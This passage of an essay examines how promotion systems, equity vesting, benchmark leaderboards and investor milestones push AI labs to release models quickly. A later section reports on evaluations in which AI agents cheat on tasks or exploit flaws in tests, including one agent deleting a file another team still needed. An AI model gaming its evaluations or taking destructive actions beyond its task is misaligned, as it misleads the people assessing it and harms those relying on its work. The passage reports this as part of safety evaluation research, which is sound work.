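The best-known complaints about promotion for launching come from Google and concern ordinary software. *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, an undated post on the blog of the software company Warp, is by a former leader of Google Sheets. Users wanted small improvements, such as better charts and a way to select separate groups of cells, often where Sheets lagged behind Excel. The engineers wanted to make these improvements, but they also wanted promotion, so the team gave priority to projects that would look better to a promotion committee. Some engineers wrote design documents after a feature was finished, just to explain it to the committee. Managers started new products that competed with Google's existing ones, because a launch was one of the best ways to get promoted.

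In that account, the pressure to launch led engineers to keep putting off the work needed to match Excel, the competing product. This makes it better evidence for self-generated pressure than most stories about haste, in which competition and bonuses encourage the same behavior.

Michael Lynch, another former Google engineer, gave a similar account in 2018. After a committee turned down his promotion, he began choosing work by how it would look to the next committee, and fixing bugs in an old data system no longer seemed worth the time. Lynch and the leader of Sheets both left Google, and people who stayed and did well might describe the system differently. Google replaced its review process in 2022, so neither account is a reliable guide to Google DeepMind today.

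The fullest account from a lab is by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. The company grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in that time, which put him among the 30% who had been there longest. In a blog post that July, he called OpenAI very meritocratic. He wrote that leaders had mostly risen by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that several very capable ones were poor at company presentations and office politics. This picture is less cynical than the one from Google, but the multitask problem remains, because a launched product is easy evidence of having carried out an idea, while a decision not to launch is hard to credit to anyone.

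French-Owen also described building Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the sprint took seven weeks. French-Owen, who had a newborn at home, worked until 11 or midnight most nights and was back in the office at seven. He called it "probably the hardest I've worked in nearly a decade". He sounded proud of the result, and nothing in the account suggests that a promotion was at stake. OpenAI aimed to launch a coding agent in 2025, and by February of that year the staff felt pressure to get one out as coding tools from other companies multiplied. The company's goal, the market and the enjoyment of building something all encouraged the fast pace, and the account doesn't separate their effects.

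Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had not seen such detail about OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else, which suggests how thin the evidence is. Larger companies have disclosed a little more. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would dismiss about 5% of its staff as its lowest performers, and it later told employees that their use of AI would count in reviews. Google told employees in April 2025 that more of them could earn its top rating, and that it would fund this by slightly reducing awards for the rating below. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, Google's change widens the gap between the prizes. But these rules cover whole companies, and they don't show whether a researcher at either company advances faster by releasing a model than by holding it back. There is hardly any public account of how promotions work at Anthropic or at xAI, Elon Musk's lab.

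### Shares that become money on a date

Much more is public about equity, meaning shares and rights to shares, which makes up a large part of pay at labs. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. Both usually vest, which means the employee earns them over time on a set schedule and loses any unvested portion by leaving early.

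Shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest, so labs have occasionally arranged for employees to sell theirs to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes one such sale, which the company was preparing in February at the same valuation it was discussing with investors for a new funding round. Under this kind of arrangement, a successful funding round raises the price employees get, which gives them a personal interest in whatever impresses investors beforehand.

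A stock listing concentrates that interest further. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion employee options and 1.03 billion stock units. The $232.5 billion pool averages $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The average exaggerates what a typical employee holds. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million.

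Employees hold so much equity that a one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $530,000 to the average holding, more than the whole promotion prize in the example above. On the first day the price rose from $83 to $97.17, adding about $7.5 million per employee on average.

When a company goes public, a lock-up normally bars insiders from selling their shares for a set period. Anthropic's was unusually loose. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus as possible dates for further sales. Over about eleven weeks, several thousand people who build or sell the company's models therefore knew when they might be able to sell shares, and good news on those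 dates would be worth more to them than usual.

### Equal pay for seven founders

The promotion tournament hardly exists among Anthropic's co-founders, who have little to gain financially by outranking one another. The company's October 2026 registration statement, the S-1 that American companies file before a listing, sets out the pay of chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei and states that "[e]ach co-founder is paid equal compensation." *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) found that each of the seven held between 231 million and 244 million shares.

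The Amodeis' 2026 awards also depend on time, not results. Each received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million stock units in February, and another 537,000 units in July. The units pay out in quarterly installments over several years after the listing, if the two stay at the company. Gerut mentions no condition about revenue or model releases. The awards amount to less than 2% of the stake each founder already owns. Their annual pay is also small beside those stakes, and KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* describes it as middling for the head of a technology company. A founder's interest in the share price comes almost entirely from the existing stake, and no particular vesting date changes it much.

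SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before its stock market listing that June. Both awards have targets for the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. The data center award ties a founder's pay directly to building more compute, and that condition would still apply if every other lab closed.

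### What executives do when their shares vest

Evidence on whether vesting dates change decisions comes from chief executives of listed companies. Alex Edmans, an economist at London Business School, and several co-authors based their studies on the fact that vesting dates depend on grants made years before, so they are unlikely to reflect what is happening at the company at the time. Executives often sell soon after their shares vest, which gives them a reason to want a high share price around that date.

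Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), found that spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's equity vested. Cutting such spending raises current profit. In a 2013 version of the study, growth in research spending, measured as a share of the company's assets, was 0.11 percentage points lower for chief executives at the 75th percentile of equity due to vest over the coming year than for those at the 25th. That difference was 37% of the average growth.

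Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto, Groen-Xu and Wang, in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018), found that companies released 20% more discretionary news, meaning news whose timing they could choose, in months when they could expect the chief executive to sell shares. Only good news increased. The share price and trading volume rose briefly, and chief executives sold during that period.

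Neither result clearly implies faster AI development. An executive who cut research spending to improve this quarter's profit would slow the lab down, because that spending includes the next training run. The cuts would probably fall on work that wouldn't bring in money until after the executive had sold their shares, and safety research with no product attached is an obvious candidate. The news study is more relevant to AI labs, since a model launch is good news that a company can time. But companies in the study released less news than usual in the months just before and after the vesting month, so a lab that behaved like them might hold back a finished model for three weeks as readily as it rushed an unfinished one.

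Research spending could fall in the quarter when equity vests because a board set the vesting schedule years earlier to match the expected end of a big project. To separate this from the effect of vesting itself, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2020) studied hundreds of American firms that let options vest early to avoid the effect of a new accounting rule. The rule reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment and later sold more equity. Vesting therefore probably causes the cuts, at least among people who control a budget.

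Most lab employees can't move a launch date on their own to suit their vesting schedule, and many have shares that vest so often that no one month stands out. Share sales and lock-up dates matter more to them than vesting dates because they affect everyone at once, including the executives who choose the launch date.

### Does equity reward caution too?

Shareholders lose money when a product causes a disaster, so equity ought to make employees more careful. The two-week delay in the previous section, which cost the lab $140 million and saved it $200 million on average, provides a check. An average employee at Anthropic holds roughly 0.004% of the company. If those sums passed straight into the company's value, the delay would cost that employee about $5,700 and save them $8,100 on average, for a net gain of $2,400 from waiting.

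A promotion tournament rewards launching sooner. In this invented example, with a $300,000 prize for promotion, launching two weeks sooner is worth about $24,000 to a team lead, ten times what the lead would gain as a shareholder by waiting. The pressure to hurry therefore comes from promotion rather than equity. A lab that moved pay from bonuses and promotions into shares that employees had to keep for a long time would make its staff more cautious.

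The words "for a long time" matter because the cost of a delay shows up at once, while a failure might take a year to come to light. An employee who has sold in the meantime gets none of the $8,100. With these numbers, a delay pays only for an employee who expects to still hold at least 70% of the shares when the failure would appear, and early sale dates make that less likely.

The kind of equity employees hold also affects their appetite for risk. An option is worth nothing if the share price ends below the exercise price, which is the amount the holder must pay for the share, so the holder of a new option has less to lose from a gamble. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to move an $83 share up or down by $20. A share gains nothing on average, but an option to buy at $83 ends up worth $20 or nothing, an average of $10, so its owner would like the launch to go ahead. Cameron puts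 the average exercise price of Anthropic's employee options at $2.91, and an option with an exercise price that low rises and falls almost exactly like a share. The incentive to gamble therefore applies mainly to recent recruits with recently priced options.

A company's shares can't fall below zero, so neither patient shareholders nor cheap options help with harm to other people. Anthropic's governance partly accounts for this. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' interests against those of people it affects, and a trust can elect most of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake.

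### Staff who believe in the danger

All of these calculations treat employees as if they cared only about money, and at labs that is plainly wrong. Some joined because they were worried about AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, on colleagues' fear that the technology could cause human extinction: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees usually hold the most equity as well, so wealth has evidently not talked them out of the worry. Each of the founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges aren't legally binding. (A pledge weakens the wish to be rich, but someone who wants to give away billions still has a reason to like a high share price.)

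Employees who care about safety take care without a bonus, which should soften the multitask problem. It is less clear whether their motives slow a lab down. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee with that fear can want each test done cautiously and still want the lab to move fast overall.

Equity can also keep worried employees from leaving or speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back vested shares.

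Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, where equity began to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Other researchers who left labs over safety had mostly been there for years, presumably long enough for their stock to vest.

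Coxon's own explanation for the race was competition, not equity. He described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Giving up his shares makes his testimony more credible, since he had less reason to flatter the company or protect its share price. It doesn't make him an authority on incentives he may never have seen at work, such as any that affected how executives chose a launch date before a share sale.

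Coxon also thought the fear of competitors sometimes went too far, and said "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped justify pushing ahead. By his account, the hurry at Anthropic was driven mostly by rivals, even where the threat was smaller than his colleagues believed.

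## Benchmarks and leaderboards as targets

Promotion committees and investors can all read a new model's test scores, though few can judge the model for themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models, teams or staff by a score. Labs use both as targets. How much urgency a target creates, and whether any would remain without competitors, depends on what the lab compares its score with.

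### A score's path through a lab

Labs publish little about how they use scores internally, but the usual process is easy to infer. Early in a project, managers might aim for 80% on a coding test where the lab's last model scored 65%. That target loses value over time, because 80% won't impress anyone once three other companies have reached it. The team therefore has to get there soon or aim higher.

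During post-training, engineers test each checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and keep the changes that raise its score. A coding benchmark can give a result overnight, while finding out whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching may take weeks and end without a clear answer. A team that plans week by week will tend to organize its work around the benchmark score, much as, in the multitask model, a bonus for shipping draws effort away from care.

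Near the end of a model's development, a lab usually has several candidate versions, each better at different things. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a clear lead on a voting leaderboard can sway the choice between them. If the lab chooses late, safety evaluators who have spent two weeks on one candidate may have to repeat part of the work on another, with fewer days left before a fixed launch date.

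The lab then puts the score at the top of its launch announcement. At this stage the pressure comes mostly from rivals, because a record may not last. A Gemini model from Google reached the top of the best-known voting leaderboard on November 14, 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model retook first place a day later. A lab that had delayed a record-breaking model for another week of tests could easily have lost its headline. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have built a better model in a week, and infer that it was testing several versions at once.

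A lab also has some choice about which number it announces. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who writes about evaluation, reports that Alejandro Cuadron got much lower scores than OpenAI did when running its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scores differed because OpenAI had adjusted the test set-up in a way that helped its model. Reiter calls this gaming, though he allows that the adjustment may be justifiable. Changing a set-up takes days rather than the months needed to train a better model, so the temptation to change it grows as the launch date approaches.

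### How votes become ratings

The voting leaderboard now called Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

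Arena gives every model a rating, R, so that the ratings fit all the votes as closely as possible. The probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. These percentages depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave them unchanged, and a model with no opponent would have no meaningful rating.

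Scores at the top of the board are now very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for November 16–22 with 1527, give or take 10, and the tenth model with 1501. By the formula, voters would choose the first over the tenth only about 54% of the time. A gain too small for most users to notice can therefore move a model several places. As in the promotion tournament, a little extra effort is most likely to decide the result when the contest is this close.

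### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about two million votes and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its main finding is that Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names and then publish a score only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 10 such variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the first three months of 2025. Meta tested its variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Its total rises to 43 when variants on a separate image leaderboard are included.

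Publishing only the best score overstates how good a model is, even without any tampering. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of 27 such errors is on average 2 standard deviations above zero, so the top-rated variant appears about 30 points better than it is. In November 2026, that was more than the gap between first and tenth place.

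More votes shrink the error. For evenly matched models, the rating formula implies roughly the following figures:

| Votes for each variant | Typical rating error | Luck in the best of 10 | Luck in the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 27,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's estimates from simulation are less reliable. The text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10.

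LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. The method behind the table gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena was probably about right on how much luck could raise a score. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margin of error, but a lab allowed to choose would still publish the higher score.

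Luck is only part of the gain, because real variants also differ in their true ratings. If those ratings also had a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average, and half of that lead would remain after any number of new votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. But "best" here means the model that visitors prefer when comparing two answers, and new votes can't correct the rating of a model that a lab has fitted to those visitors' tastes.

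Labs can also train on what visitors to Arena write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that the result didn't carry over to its own leaderboard because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment still illustrates how work aimed at one score can do little to improve performance on other tasks.

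Both sides had conflicts of interest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* notes that labs ranked by Arena also pay it for private evaluations. LMArena said that any company could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still permit several private variants, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

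Private testing matters for race pressure because a lab can run 27 variants side by side and get a higher score in a few weeks without waiting for a better model.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday in April 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's explanation for the unusual day: "that's when it was ready". One of the models, Maverick, had done very well on LMArena. But visitors had voted for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd once LMArena tested it, but cautioned that many of the gaps between models were marginal.

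The rules didn't expressly forbid this. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had correctly labeled the model "Experimental" and told reporters that it tried out all kinds of versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters. The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg later admitted Meta had optimized the ranked version for the test.

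In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg reacted by having "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was starting a company and had other complaints about Meta, but this part of his account fits what LMArena had already established.

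Competition clearly played a part, since DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had recently released a strong open-weight model and Meta was under pressure to answer it. Zuckerberg's reaction suggests that pressure also came from inside Meta, because employees whose chief executive judges them by a result have reason to make it a good one by launch day. They could tune a version for voters much faster than they could improve the underlying model. But none of these accounts explains who decided to submit the special version or why, so we can only guess at the motive.

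### A leaderboard with one company on it

If every rival stopped, a lab could still compare its score with several things, and they differ in whether they create any hurry:

| Comparison | After every rival has stopped | What makes it urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among labs | Matters until the lab is first | A competitor could take the place at any time |
| The lab's own last score | Still matters | Nothing, unless someone adds a date |
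| A fixed threshold | Matters until the lab reaches it | Nothing, unless someone adds a date |
| A trend line | Matters while outsiders expect it to continue | Every week without progress puts the lab further below the line |

Leaderboard rank is the target that depends most directly on competitors. Google held the top three places in late November 2026, so if every other lab had stopped then, rank would have given Google no further reason to hurry. If only OpenAI had continued, rank would still have given OpenAI a reason to hurry for a while, because it had no model in the top ten and could have tried to overtake its rivals' finished models.

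Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ranked first in early September with a rating of 1507, according to IT之家. Eleven weeks later it ranked sixth with 1504. Its rating had barely changed, but five other models had passed it. A model can lose its rank this way only if a competitor's model or the lab's own newer one passes it. A lab that compares each model with its predecessor loses nothing by waiting, because the predecessor's score will be the same next month.

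The voting could continue with only one company. Six of the top ten models in November were Anthropic's, and visitors can compare those with one another as easily as with Google's. A lucky score would then be a problem for the lab, because if a model's rating was 20 points too high, the next model would need a real gain of 20 points just to match it, at least until new votes corrected the error.

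Labs don't always require a new model to beat their last score before they release it, either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which entered the November ranking at 1503, level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. It was first on Arena's separate rankings for building web pages and for agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). A lab can usually find at least one leaderboard on which its new model looks like progress, because there are several to choose from.

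A fixed threshold can slow a lab down. If a model must score 80% before release and is at 74%, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. A threshold creates hurry only when it comes with a deadline, and then most of the pressure comes from the deadline.

Labs do eventually reach fixed thresholds, and a benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tests, in 2018. Models passed its human baseline in a little over a year, and passed the one for its harder successor, SuperGLUE, by early 2021. The best models score low on each replacement, so engineers have a score to raise again. Some of the demand for new tests comes from people who want to compare labs, but a lab with no rivals would want them too, because it can't tell from a saturated test whether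 its latest model is better than the last.

Arena ratings have no maximum, so they can't saturate in quite the same way, but the crowded top ten has a similar effect. The highest rating rose from 1507 to 1527 between early September and late November. The ratings of models that IT之家 listed in both months changed by at most four points, so the scale had hardly shifted. With a 20-point gap, voters would prefer the new leader to the old one about 53% of the time.

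That rise amounts to about 1.8 points a week. If Google were the only lab left and its investors expected that pace to continue, a two-week delay for safety testing would put its next model about 4 points below the trend line. The shortfall would be too small to detect in the ratings, since the margin of error on Google's top model was 10 points. A year's pause would leave it about 95 points short, well outside that margin. Such expectations would therefore do little to prevent a short delay, except through people's fear of how it might look, but they could make a long one very hard.

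There is little public evidence that outsiders hold labs to such trend lines, but labs do follow their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's November system card, which has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", a version of a scale that combines many benchmarks. That section directly follows the one on the threat of AI improving itself, which suggests that OpenAI uses the index to watch for dangerous jumps. One department could see the trend as a sign that progress is too fast, while another could conclude from the same trend that it is too slow.

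### Ranking the staff

Some of the clearest examples of leaderboards without a rival are those that rank employees instead of models. In early 2026, an employee at Meta built "Claudeonomics", an internal ranking of colleagues by their use of AI tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that it covered more than 85,000 people and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". These employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each.

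Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their token totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which Fortune (2026) calculated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Meta had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for its highest performers that January, but these reports don't link the bonuses to leaderboard rank. The ranking disappeared within days of becoming public, according to Gizmodo.

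OpenAI also had an employee leaderboard, and Microsoft had kept a similar one since January. Fortune reported in May that Amazon had told its staff token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but that several suspected managers watched it anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. By July, Meta and Amazon had dropped their tracking because people were giving AI agents useless tasks. Fortune quoted an Amazon senior vice-president telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

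The episode is a clear example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Employees competed with colleagues at the same company, so the contest did not require a rival lab. The episode is weaker evidence about the speed of AI development, because an agent that runs all night on a pointless task uses compute without bringing the next model any closer. A token ranking could even slow a lab down.

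Managers may have had a better reason for allowing the rankings than it seems. One long-serving Meta engineer guessed, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, that the real purpose was to collect examples of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. If so, employees competing for titles were also helping the company try to catch up with its rivals. The guess is unconfirmed, but the two motives can easily coexist.

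### Scores that reward caution

Scores are useful because they limit what companies can credibly claim. Without shared tests, a lab could call any model the best in the world, and outsiders would have little to check the claim against. A leaderboard exposed the gap between the two versions of Maverick. And if a safety result is as visible as a coding score, managers can reward people for improving it, which they can't do with careful work that nobody measures.

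The most ambitious attempt so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, each run several times. In one, a user asked an agent to free space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

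OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The order among the models that cheated least means little, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size couldn't explain a gap between 1% and 50%.

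Gray Swan avoids two of Arena's problems by keeping its test items private, so labs can't easily train on them, and by publishing every result. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating ranking. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. A lab could therefore advertise whichever safety ranking suits it, as it can with capability rankings.

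The tracker is too new to have changed anyone's release date, and Gray Swan tests models after they are released. Google had already greatly reduced cheating between Gemini 3.8 Flash and its Gemini 4 models, which scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, before any public ranking existed. One likely reason is that customers want reliable agents. They would still want them if Google had no competitors, though they would have less power to insist.

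Cheating also undermines the capability scores that labs are chasing. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the share of cybersecurity test runs with an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 attempts in 475 runs). It adds that neither questioning the models nor reading their reasoning caught every case.

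AISI's researchers check runs by hand before they publish a result. A lab that needs a score in time for an announcement has an incentive to skip this check, because it takes time and could lower the score.

A safety score can slow a lab down if executives use it as a condition for release. For example, they could refuse to launch any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs. That rule doesn't depend on having a rival, and it gives the safety team a measurable reason to delay the product team's launch. It would also make 5% a target. Engineers short of time might then train the model until it stopped cheating in the scenarios they knew about, without checking what it does in others.

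## Investor milestones and computing contracts

A lab that misses its own benchmark target can set a new one. Missing a target in a financing contract is more serious, because an investor may be withholding billions of dollars until the lab reaches it. Labs have also promised to pay for compute many years ahead. Both kinds of contract would still bind a lab if all its competitors stopped.

### Why investors pay in parts

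Investors in young companies often hold back part of their investment as a milestone tranche, which they pay only when the company reaches an agreed target, such as a level of sales or a working prototype. If the company misses the target, the investors keep that money. Founders accept these terms partly because investors pay more for shares when they don't have to risk the whole sum at the start.

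In the earlier example, a two-week safety delay cost an imaginary lab $140 million in revenue and saved it $200 million on average, so the delay was worthwhile. A tranche of investment tied to a release date can reverse that result. Suppose an investor will pay the lab another $5 billion if it releases the model by the end of the quarter, and the delay would make it miss that date. The lab could probably raise the $5 billion elsewhere, but if new investors insisted on terms 10% worse, the delay would cost another $500 million, or $640 million in all. Because that is more than the $200 million saved, even a lab that made decisions as one person would launch without the delay.

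Nearly all of this effect comes from the deadline. If the investor paid the $5 billion whenever the model came out, a two-week delay would cost the lab only two weeks' return on the money, about $19 million at 10% a year, and waiting would be worthwhile again. A deadline also makes little difference to a lab that will easily meet it or has no chance of meeting it.

Founders can also make a target look closer than it is. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha called this window dressing in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003). An entrepreneur who fears that an investor will stop funding the project works on short-term results, even at the project's expense. Cornelli and Yosha proposed giving the investor securities that convert into shares. Exaggerating progress would then tempt the investor to convert and take a larger part of the company. A lab whose milestone was a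 leaderboard score could easily inflate it by testing many variants and publishing the best.

### Companies with only one drug

A company with a single product has a further reason to keep developing it. If a drug has a 10% chance of success, the next trial costs $20 million and success would be worth $150 million, shareholders should expect to lose $5 million by continuing. A large company would drop the drug and move its staff to another. In a company with no other drug, dropping it probably means closing. The managers would lose their jobs, and the $20 million isn't theirs, so they have a strong reason to run the trial.

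In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein looked for this behavior among drug companies. They followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies, and compared established companies with early-stage ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. Phase I tests a drug on a few people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II tests whether it seems to work, and Phase III tests it on far more patients before the company applies for approval.

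Early-stage companies were more likely than mature ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. If these companies had simply had worse drugs, they should have dropped more of them after Phase I. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers at early-stage companies were reluctant to give up their only real prospect. Competition doesn't easily explain the difference, since both groups were developing cancer drugs in the same years.

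The pattern was stronger among early-stage companies with large cash reserves. A company short of money has to persuade investors before each trial, and they can refuse, while one with large reserves can continue without asking. In this study, dependence on investors probably slowed companies down, whereas the hypothetical $5 billion tranche has the opposite effect. Investors can do either, because those who can judge the evidence will stop a weak project, while those who pay for meeting a date or a headline number will speed it up.

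OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the early-stage companies because they depend on one line of products, while Google DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. On this evidence, Google should find it easier to abandon a disappointing model. But a lab that drops a model usually has another in training, so it doesn't face closure. Continuing with a weak drug is also different from rushing a good one, and a drug company still needs a regulator's approval at the end.

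### How the large deals work

In 2025 and 2026, the largest labs signed several deals in which part of the payment depended on a later event:

| Deal | Paid at the start | Held back | What releases the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI, March 2025 | $10 billion | $30 billion | The end of the year, with $20 billion also depending on a corporate restructuring |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Nothing | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Installing AMD's chips, and AMD's share price |
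| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion | $35 billion | An undisclosed event, a stock listing or Amazon's own choice |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Commercial milestones |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | $10 billion | $30 billion | Performance targets |

The deal between Amazon and OpenAI is the best documented, because Amazon had to file the terms with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed the filings, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock by the end of March and could buy the other $35 billion whenever it liked. Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies blacked out the definition of that event. It would also have to buy them if OpenAI listed its stock, though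 not until at least five business days after OpenAI's public filing. Amazon's obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a linked agreement to develop products together ended.

Nobody has confirmed that the hidden event is the arrival of AGI, though many accounts treat it that way. GeekWire attributed the idea to speculation by The Verge and others. The guess was reasonable because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has an AGI clause. But Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His statement doesn't quite rule out an AGI condition, since a clause that releases money when AGI arrives is different from one that ends a deal.

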